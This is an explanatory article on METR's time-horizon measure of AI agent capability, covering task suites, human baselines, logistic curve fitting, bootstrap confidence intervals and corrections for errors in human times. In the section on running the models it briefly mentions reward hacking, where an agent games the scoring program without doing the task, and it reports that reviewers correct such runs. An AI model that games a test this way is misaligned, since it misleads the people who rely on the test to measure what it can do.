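# Confidence intervals and benchmark saturation in tests of autonomous AI capability

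## What a time horizon is and how it is estimated

In an autonomous-capability test, an AI agent must complete a task without help, and a scoring program then checks the work. The agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next.

The best-known summary of such tests is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit, introduced in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds in about half its attempts at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and it does better on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates, and many forecasts of AI progress start from the rising line in that plot. The individual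 points are far less certain than the line makes them look, and the strongest models can now do most of the tasks METR used for its earlier estimates.

### Why raw scores do not make a trend

Most AI benchmarks have a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. In the interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), Rein, one of the researchers behind the time horizon measure, says that models usually do very badly on a benchmark at first. Developers then improve the models until scores are near 100%, or as near as errors in the test allow. After that, the test can't measure further progress, and researchers write a harder one.

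Suppose one model scored 60% on a reading test in 2019 and a far more capable model scores 60% on a software-repair test in 2025. Neither test provides the information needed to convert one score into the other. Points don't have a fixed size within a single test either, since ten of them may come from a batch of near-identical easy questions or from a few very hard ones. Scores become even harder to interpret when test designers pick questions because the models of the time get them wrong. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the time horizon, gives this way of selecting questions as one reason such scores are hard to compare with human performance.

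Kwa and colleagues adapt item response theory, a family of statistical methods for examinations. Examiners normally use it to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. This gives ability in arbitrary units. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty beforehand, as the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it, so they can express ability in minutes and hours. Because they can time people on both a three-second question and an eight-hour project, they can place a 2019 model and a 2026 model on the same scale.

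Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, questioned whether human time is a good measure of difficulty. People who can multiply two-digit numbers by hand need a couple of minutes to do it, and people who can solve a simple differential equation need about as long, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. Models were already solving olympiad problems that very few people can solve while failing at slightly fiddly errands, and a scale based on how rare a skill is would miss that weakness. On this view, time stands in for something like the number of steps a task requires. Rein called the argument speculative, and it's best to treat it as a working assumption that the data can support or undermine.

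### The tasks

METR draws its tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is the largest and covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take people from about a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench is a handful of open-ended machine learning research problems, each meant to take a person eight hours. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single-step questions that take people 1 to 30 seconds. METR wrote SWAA so that the plot could include models from 2019 to 2022, which fail at nearly all longer tasks.

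The first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite to 228 tasks: 157 from HCAST, 5 from RE-Bench and the same 66 from SWAA as in TH1. Similar tasks form a task family. For instance, one family asks for crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can build the three-by-three grid has a fair chance of building the five-by-five.

At the easy end, a SWAA question lists four file names, including "credentials.txt", and asks which file probably holds a password. A task of medium difficulty is to write a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small table of data, which takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One RE-Bench problem is to repair a language model whose embeddings, the internal representations of words, have been scrambled. All of these tasks have a definite end state that a program can check, which much real work lacks.

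### Timing people

For HCAST, METR hired professionals who averaged about five years of relevant experience and had them work in the same computer environment as the agents. Each timed attempt by a person is called a baseline. METR recorded screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people on the same task. Across all three task collections, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

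METR measured human time differently for the other two task collections, RE-Bench and SWAA. On RE-Bench, people had a fixed eight hours and were told to score as high as they could, so the human time is eight hours by definition. The pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. For SWAA, METR's own staff answered questions in a small web application that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds of overhead, which would badly distort the timing of a question that takes two seconds.

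People take different amounts of time on the same task, so METR combines the times of the successful attempts into one figure using the geometric mean. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms and converting back. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR uses the geometric mean because a few people take several times as long as the rest, and they would dominate an ordinary average. METR estimates the effect of this choice at about 25%.

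Leaving out the failures is more debatable. Kwa and colleagues argue that many people failed for reasons with no bearing on a model: they lacked the particular expertise, got bored, or gave up early because the pay scheme made it worth moving on to the next task. But a person's failure after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that, and ignoring it makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Rein told AXRP that survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, could make use of the failures, but only with more people per task than METR had. Many baselines were discarded, since only 286 of the 558 on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to the people themselves, they got a human 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying people for up to eight. They consider that figure artificially low, for the same reasons they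 give for leaving out the failures.

When METR has no usable human time for a task, it uses an expert's estimate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the 228 tasks rely on such estimates, and that the tasks people did try typically had about four attempts each. METR's fit treats every human time, measured or estimated, as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) set out to remove this simplification in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*.

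### Running the models

METR first tries a new model on a small, separate set of tasks to find a scaffold that suits it, then runs it on the full suite. The same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so each task needs several runs. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts its estimates, reports six runs per task, or roughly a thousand per model.

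METR scores every run as a pass or a fail. Many tasks have only these two outcomes. For tasks whose scoring program returns a grade, METR sets a pass mark at the level of human performance. Reviewers check runs that show signs of reward hacking, in which an agent games the scoring program without doing the task, and correct the score where necessary. Each model's results then form a list that pairs the human time of each task with the share of runs in which the model passed it.

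### From passes and failures to a curve

Put human time on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and the share of passes on the vertical one. The points start near the top left and drift down to the right, with plenty of scatter. The success curve is a smooth line through them. METR uses the logistic curve, an S-shape with two adjustable numbers:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

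Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and the logarithms are natural. The function σ turns any number into a probability, taking 0 to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1 and large negative numbers to nearly 0. The fit estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is σ(0), or one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β is the slope, and the larger it is, the more sharply success drops off once tasks get longer than h.

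The equation is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranged, it becomes

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

With β = 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. Solving for t gives the human time at which the model succeeds with any chosen probability p, which is the general formula for a horizon:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the formula returns h. For p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4.

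A hypothetical model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon close to the 11 hours 59 minutes that METR reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Its 80% horizon is 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.19 hours, or just under 1 hour 12 minutes, which is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. A second model with the same h and a slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of three hours, making it much more useful to anyone who needs four successes out of five.

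Kwa and colleagues describe five tasks of very different lengths. The last column applies the worked curve to each of them.

| Task | Human time | Chance of success, h = 12 hours, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | 99.7% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 93% |
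| Write a script that converts data between formats, with the rules to be inferred from examples | 56 minutes | 82% |
| Speed up a financial backtesting tool with custom graphics-processor code | 8 hours | 56% |

The predicted success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, to 40% at 24 hours, which is double the horizon, and 30% at 48 hours. Slopes from different papers can be compared directly only if they use the same logarithm base. Nguyen and Fithian use base 2, in which a natural-log slope of 0.6 becomes about 0.42 for the same curve.

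METR estimates h and β by maximum likelihood, a standard method that finds the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. Because a family of n tasks may test a single skill, each of its tasks gets a weight of 1/√n instead of 1. A family of 16 tasks therefore has the same total weight as four independent tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also define the time horizon formally. They treat METR's suite as a sample from a large population of tasks. The success curve is the model's average success rate across all tasks in that population with human time t, and the horizon at p is the human time at which this average equals p. A time horizon therefore depends on both the model and the population of tasks, which the everyday description doesn't make clear. The same model would have a different horizon on legal research or laboratory biology.

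METR uses the 50% level mainly because a suite of this size can measure it, though most employers would want a higher success rate. Kwa and colleagues also reported 80% horizons, which were four to six times shorter for the models of the time, and judged levels near 95% too high to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of human time, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them broken. If two tasks in a hundred are faulty, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. The formula still gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds for the worked example, but that figure reflects the assumed shape of the curve much more than anything METR observed.

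### Two misreadings

A twelve-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person twelve hours, not, as people often assume, to how long the agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent that spent a week on a ten-minute problem would not have a one-week horizon as a result. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. A long task in METR's sense is hard to divide this way, like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes the next fault.

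A twelve-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an employer could hand over half of all twelve-hour jobs. One reason is that the 50% is an average over tasks with very different success rates. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the last group, and the horizon can't be used to predict which group a new task belongs to.

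The human times also come from people who had never seen the project. Kwa and colleagues gave several real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to both the staff who maintained it and outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long; one repair took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. So a twelve-hour horizon is closer to twelve hours of work for a capable newcomer, and an experienced employee might finish it in an hour or two.

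A time horizon also depends on the subject matter of the tasks. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the method to tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Some work is worth delegating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot.

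### Ranges and doubling times

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that would capture the true value 95% of the time if repeated many times with fresh samples. METR computes it with a bootstrap, repeatedly resampling its own data and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, the first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR note discussing this estimate, one of the 2025 paper's main authors says they have no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

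The doubling time is the calendar time it takes for the horizon of the best models to double. To estimate it, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The success curves do not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the first stage of the method does not force the horizons to grow steadily.

The March 2025 paper became famous for finding that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. The paper's current version estimates the doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The horizon grew from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 to 110 minutes for its o3, which is between eleven and twelve doublings. The horizons of frontier models have since grown well beyond that. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably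 measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

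## What the published confidence interval measures

METR's first range for Claude Opus 4.5 had an upper end more than eleven times its lower end. Most of that width comes from the task suite, TH1. It had few long tasks, and another selection of equally reasonable ones could easily have produced a horizon half or twice as long. A small part of the width comes from the model itself, which may pass a given task one day and fail it the next.

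### Redrawing the task suite

In principle METR could build a hundred suites, test the model on each and look at how far the horizons scatter. Writing and timing tasks costs far too much for that, so METR uses a bootstrap, which makes imitation suites out of the real one. It draws items from the real suite with replacement, which means that one draw can contain the same item twice and miss another altogether. METR's bootstrap is hierarchical: it redraws at three levels, one inside the other. METR goes through these steps separately for each model:

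1. Draw 79 task families from the 79 in the suite, with replacement.
2. Within each of those families, draw as many tasks as the family contains, again with replacement.
3. For each of those tasks, redraw the model's recorded passes and failures in the same way.
4. Recompute the family weights and refit the success curve, which gives a new h and a new β.
5. Repeat many times, sort the values of h, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span the 95% interval.

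Kwa and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions, so the ends of an interval are roughly the 250th and 9,750th values. Each repetition redraws from existing results, so the model doesn't attempt any tasks again.

On average, a redraw leaves out about 29 of the 79 families and includes others two or three times. The refitted horizon is longer if the redraw leaves out several families of long tasks that the model failed, and shorter if it includes those families twice.

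METR redraws families first because a model's results on tasks in the same family are correlated. The largest family has 20 tasks, and a model with the right skill may pass nearly all of them. If METR redrew single tasks from the whole suite, almost every redraw would include about 20 tasks from that family, and the resulting spread would not show how much the estimate depends on METR's decision to include it. When METR redraws whole families, a redraw can leave that family out.

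### The question it answers

The interval shows how far a model's estimated horizon would probably have moved if METR had tested it on another set of similar tasks. It doesn't measure the much smaller change that would come from running the same tasks again.

METR has some evidence on how much results vary between runs. In January 2026 it moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software for running agents, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and checked the change by testing five models on the TH1 tasks under both systems. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 289 minutes under Vivaria and 270 under Inspect, and that of o3 was 94 and 78. The largest shifts were about a third, for GPT-4o (from 9.2 minutes to 6) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 122 to 164). These shifts include the effect of a new scaffold as well as chance, but they are small compared with the interval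 for Opus 4.5, which ran from 104 to 1,285 minutes. METR says its intervals overstate the variation between runs.

The bootstrap requires a set of tasks drawn at random from some population, but METR didn't choose its tasks that way. According to a METR note on the limits of the method, its staff mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two.

The change from TH1 to TH1.1 provides a rough test of how much this matters. TH1.1 kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, some of them revised, and added 73. Because the suites overlap so much, the new estimates should nearly always fall inside the old intervals. Most did, but the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes on TH1, with an interval from 4.0 to 16.1, to 3.6 minutes on TH1.1. The new software may explain part of the drop. METR also thinks the added tasks likely come from a slightly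 different distribution of difficulty. A bootstrap on the old suite could not account for that difference, because it only resamples tasks already in the suite.

The interval also leaves out errors in the human times and errors from the assumed shape of the success curve. Including the errors in the human times would widen it by 14%, according to ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. METR still ranks the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of all its choices in analyzing the results.

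### Why the range is about a factor of two

METR's confidence intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. They are this wide because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a small error in the measured rate produces a large error in the estimated time horizon.

The hypothetical model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 is expected to pass 50% of 12-hour tasks. If METR gave it a new set of these tasks and it passed 60%, its odds of success at 12 hours would be 1.5 instead of 1. Because the odds equal (h/t)^β, its new horizon would be 12 × 1.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 23.6 hours. If it passed 40%, its horizon would be 6.1 hours. A change of ten percentage points would therefore roughly double or halve the horizon. With a slope of 1, the same change would raise or lower it by a factor of only 1.5.

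A test with a few dozen tasks is too small to measure a success rate to within ten points. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 60 independent tasks, the standard error of its pass rate (the typical size of the chance error) is √(0.25/60), or about 6.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far, or 13 points, in each direction.

Standard likelihood theory leads to a general formula, if one holds β fixed. Suppose the model attempts a task once, and let S be 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The log-likelihood of that result is S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p), where p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)). Its first derivative with respect to ln h is β(S − p), and its second derivative is −β²p(1 − p). Adding up over independent tasks and reversing the sign gives β²Σp(1 − p), the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around the best estimate. The standard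 error is approximately one over its square root:

SE(ln h) ≈ 1/(β√Σp(1 − p))

The 95% interval runs from h divided by e^(1.96 × SE) to h multiplied by the same factor. When all the tasks lie near the crossing, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25. With 60 tasks, these terms sum to 15, so the standard error is 1/(0.6 × √15) ≈ 0.43 and the interval extends a factor of 2.3 each way. With 16 tasks, they sum to 4, so the standard error is about 0.83 and the factor is about 5.

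Tasks away from the crossing provide less information about the horizon, because p(1 − p) shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable. For the 12-hour model, a 56-minute task provides 58% as much information as a task at the crossing, a nine-minute task 25%, and a three-second question about 1%. The 66 SWAA questions therefore add almost no information about a modern model's horizon.

The formula also works reasonably well for the real suite. If tasks are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale, with ρ of them for every 2.72-fold increase in length, Σp(1 − p) comes to ρ/β and the standard error simplifies to 1/√(βρ). TH1.1 has 162 tasks outside SWAA, with lengths from about a minute to 30 hours, so ρ is about 22. With β = 0.6, the interval extends by a factor of 1.7 in each direction. This is too narrow because it ignores the similarity between tasks in the same family. Treating the 74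 families outside SWAA as the independent units reduces ρ to about 10 and raises the factor to 2.2. METR's TH1.1 intervals for models with horizons between one hour and a little over five extend by factors of 1.6 to 2.3, close to this range. The approximation breaks down for models near the top of the suite, where there are too few longer tasks to constrain the curve and the fit cannot estimate h and β separately with any precision.

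### Why more runs help little

METR has about a thousand runs per model, but most of them repeat a task the model has already attempted. Repeats tend to have the same result, so these runs provide less information than a thousand independent runs would.

Nguyen and Fithian measured this tendency. They grouped METR's runs by model and task, then counted how many groups were all passes or all failures. If the runs were independent and succeeded with the probabilities given by the fitted curves, about 60% of the groups would be all passes or all failures, mostly because many tasks are very easy or very hard for a given model. The actual share was 83%.

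The discrepancy is larger on tasks close to a model's horizon in length, where it has about a 50% chance of success. Six independent runs at those odds would all succeed or all fail about 3% of the time. METR found that GPT-5's runs all agreed on about two-thirds of such tasks. Human completion time evidently leaves out much of what makes a particular task hard for a particular model, and those omitted factors are the same on every run.

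Suppose a model follows the GPT-5 pattern exactly and has a 50% chance of passing each task with mixed results. With 60 tasks and one run each, the standard error of its pass rate is 6.5 points. Six runs per task reduce it to 5.5 points, and unlimited runs would reduce it only to 5.3. If METR instead used the same 360 runs on 360 different tasks, the standard error would be 2.6 points. Running each task six times therefore reduces the standard error about as much as running 1.4 times as many tasks once each.

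The bootstrap has to redraw families and tasks as well as runs because runs within the same family or task are correlated. An analyst who treated all 360 runs as independent would report a horizon accurate to within a factor of 1.4, when the correct factor is about 2. Nguyen and Fithian include the correlation in their statistical model, which gives less weight to tasks with many runs because the extra runs are largely redundant.

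### What more tasks did

TH1.1 shows what happens when METR adds tasks instead. Besides enlarging the suite, METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. Several models have estimates on both suites:

| Model | TH1 horizon, minutes (95% interval) | TH1.1 horizon, minutes (95% interval) | Upper end divided by lower end, TH1 → TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
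| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | 11.5 → 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 → 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | 3.4 → 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | 3.3 → 2.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | 4.0 → 4.7 |

If METR had added the new tasks evenly across all lengths, a suite 34% larger would have narrowed every interval by about 14% on a logarithmic scale. Instead, the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed by 40%, and the one for GPT-5 barely changed. Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, so the added long tasks narrowed its interval the most. GPT-5's interval probably changed little because its estimate moved up to lengths where tasks are scarcer.

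The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed mostly at the upper end, which fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Under TH1, some redraws contained hardly any long tasks that the model had failed, so the fitted curve could extend to very long human times. With 31 long tasks, this happens less often. The improvement is somewhat less reliable than it looks, though, because METR has measured human times for only five of those 31 tasks and relies on estimates for the others.

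Narrowing the interval further would take many more tasks, because its width shrinks only with the square root of the number of independent tasks. Going from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.4 would take four times as many, or about 900. To measure a horizon to within 10%, METR would need roughly 12,000 tasks, as varied as the present ones.

### How few tasks can carry a result

Critics of METR's plot have pointed out that TH1 contained only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' horizons for most of 2025. HCAST's designers have published short descriptions of its tasks, so a developer could train a model on similar ones, even unintentionally. The model could then get one or two more HCAST tasks right, which would raise its horizon.

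The criticism is partly right. By the precision formula, 14 tasks alone would locate a horizon only to within a factor of nearly 6. METR's intervals for those models were much narrower because the estimates also used tasks outside the one-to-four-hour range. With a two-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, a 15-minute task and a 16-hour task each provide about 70% as much information as a two-hour one. But the narrower intervals depend on the assumed logistic curve, and 14 tasks are too few to show whether success between one and four hours departs from it.

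By the same mathematics, when a model passes one task that it previously failed, ln h rises by about 1/(βΣp(1 − p)). The horizon h then grows by 12% if the test has the equivalent of 60 independent tasks near the crossing, and by 50% if it has the equivalent of 16.

Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 34 are public: one SWAA question, 28 HCAST tasks and all five RE-Bench problems. METR recomputed the models' time horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

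A model that had memorized the public tasks would show this kind of sharp fall on private ones. But Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorization. METR then looked for the source of the drop by comparing Opus 4.6 with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, which had already passed 28 of the 34 public tasks on every run. Opus 4.6 could improve on only the other six. Four of those were optimization problems from RE-Bench, where success rates rose from 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% to 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%, respectively. Opus 4.6 is also strong on optimization in other tests. METR interprets the drop as a sign that a few tasks can change a horizon greatly, and the evidence fits that interpretation reasonably well. Leaving out the public tasks also removes a whole type of work from the suite, so the 7-hour figure measures a somewhat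 different quantity. It still lies within the 95% interval for the full suite, which *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives as 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Comparing two models

The models all attempt the same tasks, but METR computes the published intervals with a separate bootstrap for each model, as if each had its own set of tasks. Tasks that take humans the same time vary a great deal in how hard they are for models, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon. Much of the error is therefore shared, and the shared part cancels when one horizon is divided by another.

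If two models' log-horizons each have standard error s, and their errors have correlation r, then the standard error of the log of their ratio is s√(2(1 − r)). The ratio is therefore less certain than either horizon when r is below 0.5, equally certain at 0.5, and more certain above it. Kwa and colleagues call the errors "highly correlated". The METR note on limitations makes a weaker claim, that the error bars for comparisons are only a bit smaller than those for individual horizons, which would put r slightly above 0.5.

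Suppose r is 0.6 and s is 0.43, the figure for 60 tasks. Model A has a horizon of two hours, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.6 hours. Model B has a horizon of five hours, with an interval from 2.2 to 11.6 hours. The ratio of the horizons is 2.5, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.3. That interval excludes 1, so B is ahead even though the two models' intervals overlap between 2.2 and 4.6 hours.

Requiring that two models' confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference between their horizons, even if the models were tested on separate suites. Intervals of this width overlap unless one horizon is at least 5.4 times the other, but on separate suites a ratio of 3.3 is statistically significant at the 5% level. On a shared suite with r = 0.6, a ratio of 2.1 is enough.

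A proper comparison of two models uses a paired bootstrap. In each repetition, the analyst draws one set of families and tasks, refits both models' curves to it, and records the ratio of the two horizons. The middle 95% of these ratios is the confidence interval. This interval can't be calculated from the published ranges, but METR also publishes the results for each task.

A paired test can detect a difference between two results even when their confidence intervals overlap, as happened when METR changed its software. The intervals for o3's two horizons, 49 to 171 minutes and 39 to 150, largely overlapped. METR then took the difference between the two success rates on each task and used a paired t-test to check whether the average difference was zero. This removes the effect of task difficulty because each task is compared with itself. o3 and GPT-4o both did significantly better under Vivaria.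 The difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not significant, even though its horizon had shifted by a third.

Pairing removes only the errors that two models share. When METR left out the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40% while most others hardly moved, so its lead over them shrank by a similar proportion. Two models with different strengths can swap ranks when the mix of tasks changes, and a paired interval for them will rightly be wide. The suite cannot confirm small leads, with or without pairing. According to the METR note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. At r = 0.6, confirming a 20% lead would take about a thousand independent tasks near the two models' horizons.

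## Errors the interval leaves out: human times and the shape of the curve

The bootstrap measures sampling error, which METR could reduce by adding tasks. Even with thousands more tasks, the published horizon could still be wrong because other errors stay the same in every redraw. One is measurement error in the human times: if METR recorded 16 hours for a task that really takes six, every refit that includes the task uses 16. METR also fits a logistic curve in all 10,000 repetitions, so if success falls with task length in some other pattern, every curve contains the same modelling error.

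For most models, these errors are small compared with the published interval. They are larger for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to estimate the right-hand side of their success curves well.

### How accurate the human times are

METR's human times for all but five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1 are estimates. METR also revised the human times of 26 of the 155 tasks it kept when it replaced TH1 with TH1.1.

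In March 2026 Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, measured the errors in the human task times. To measure the error in baselines, Barry used tasks that several people had completed and treated each person's time as the true length multiplied by a random factor. To measure the error in estimates, Barry used tasks that METR had estimated first and people had completed later. About 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of 3 of the true length, and about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of 4.

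Barry describes both errors as lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.78 for one baseline and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging n successful baselines divides the 0.78 by √n, so four baselines reduce it to 0.39, and 80% of such averages are within a factor of 1.65 of the true length.

The effect of these errors on a horizon depends on whether they are independent from task to task. The logistic formula contains only the ratio h/t, so if every recorded time were twice the true one, every horizon would be exactly double its true value. The curves would fit as well as before, so the models' results could not reveal the mistake. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.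 That could happen if METR's recruits were all unusually slow, or all unusually fast, for their profession. It is an extreme case, because METR timed many people and their differences partly average out.

Independent errors in the human times matter much less, because an overestimate on one task offsets an underestimate on another. This is why including them widened ErnestScribbler's intervals by only 14%. If that figure refers to a logarithmic scale, an interval that extends a factor of 2 each way would grow to a factor of 2.2.

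### Why the longest times are probably too long

Independent errors don't cancel at the ends of the scale. When a task has one of the longest recorded times, it's usually both because the task is long and because METR's figure is too high.

Suppose the true lengths of tasks are lognormal, with a median of 40 minutes and a standard deviation of 2 in natural logarithms, a plausible spread for tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. METR's figure for one task is 20 hours. The best guess at the true length t is then

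ln t = ln 40 + w(ln 1,200 − ln 40), where w = 4/(4 + v)

with times in minutes. Here 4 is the variance of the true lengths and v is the variance of the error. For an estimate, v is 1.05², which makes w about 0.78 and the best guess 9.6 hours, less than half the recorded figure. For a task that four people have completed, v is only 0.15 and the best guess is nearly 18 hours. Most of METR's longest tasks have estimates, so they are where the exaggeration is likely to be worst.

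If a task is listed at 20 hours but takes a person about ten, a model that passes it gets credit for about twice the work it did. Errors in the human times also flatten the success curve by mixing short tasks in with long ones. For a model with a horizon in the middle of the suite, this hardly moves the point where the curve crosses 50%. A very strong model passes most of the tasks, so METR estimates its 50% point mainly by extending the curve from shorter tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. At the 80% level, flattening instead makes the horizon too short.

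Barry tried two ways of correcting this in the METR note. One was to cap every human time at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and those of older models changed less. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, which Barry takes as a sign that the long horizons aren't caused by gross overestimates of human times on long tasks. Capping the times would lower horizons somewhat even if METR's times were correct. The cap also doesn't correct errors below eight hours, such as a two-hour task that METR lists as taking six.

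The other method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), estimates the effect of noise by adding more of it:

1. Multiply each recorded human time by a random factor. One dose of noise has the variance Barry measured: 0.78²/n for a task with n successful baselines and 1.05² for an estimate. The SWAA times stay as they are.
2. Do this 200 times at each of several doses λ, and refit the model's success curve each time.
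3. Find the number b for which exp(bλ) best describes the ratio of the new horizons to the original one.
4. Set λ to −1, which amounts to removing the one dose already in the data. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by exp(−b).

For Claude Opus 4.6, b is about 0.45. Adding the same amount of noise again lengthens the horizon by a little over half on average, and removing that amount shortens it by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction made little difference to 50% horizons.

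The result is rough because nobody can subtract noise from the recorded times, so SIMEX has to extend a trend into a region with no data. The simulated horizons also varied widely, and with one extra dose of noise, Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from unchanged to 150% higher. Barry judges that noise may have raised frontier horizons enough to justify cutting them by about 30%, but that any cut from 0 to 60% is possible.

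The correction also depends on how the errors arose. SIMEX assumes that recorded times scatter around the true ones. But an expert might give a typical figure for a whole group of tasks, so that the true times scatter around the estimate. Recorded times would then be right on average even for the longest tasks. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) uses Barry's noise figures for a different analysis and notes that SIMEX would overcorrect for errors of this kind.

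### Failed attempts pull the other way

Both of Barry's corrections shorten the horizons of the strongest models. But ErnestScribbler finds that counting the failed baselines METR leaves out raises horizons by 28 to 47%.

An increase of that size would raise the SIMEX figure for Opus 4.6 to between 9.8 and 11.2 hours, not far below the published 12. Nobody has fitted the two corrections together, and multiplying them is only a rough guide. The increase may also be too large, because some people failed for reasons unrelated to a task's length. Still, concluding from the noise correction alone that METR overstates its best models by a third leaves out an error of similar size in the opposite direction.

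ErnestScribbler also describes a possible bias that nobody outside METR can check. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary professional would need. This would understate the horizons of recent models relative to those of older ones. Unlike a uniform error in human times, it would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test for this bias.

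### How failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

The logistic curve has thin tails, so it predicts a success rate very close to 100% on tasks far shorter than the horizon. Real models occasionally fail such tasks, and these failures weigh very heavily in a maximum likelihood fit. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 50% lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or 0.69. A failure at a predicted 99.9% lowers it by ln 1,000, or 6.9, ten times as much. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, with lower predictions for easy tasks.

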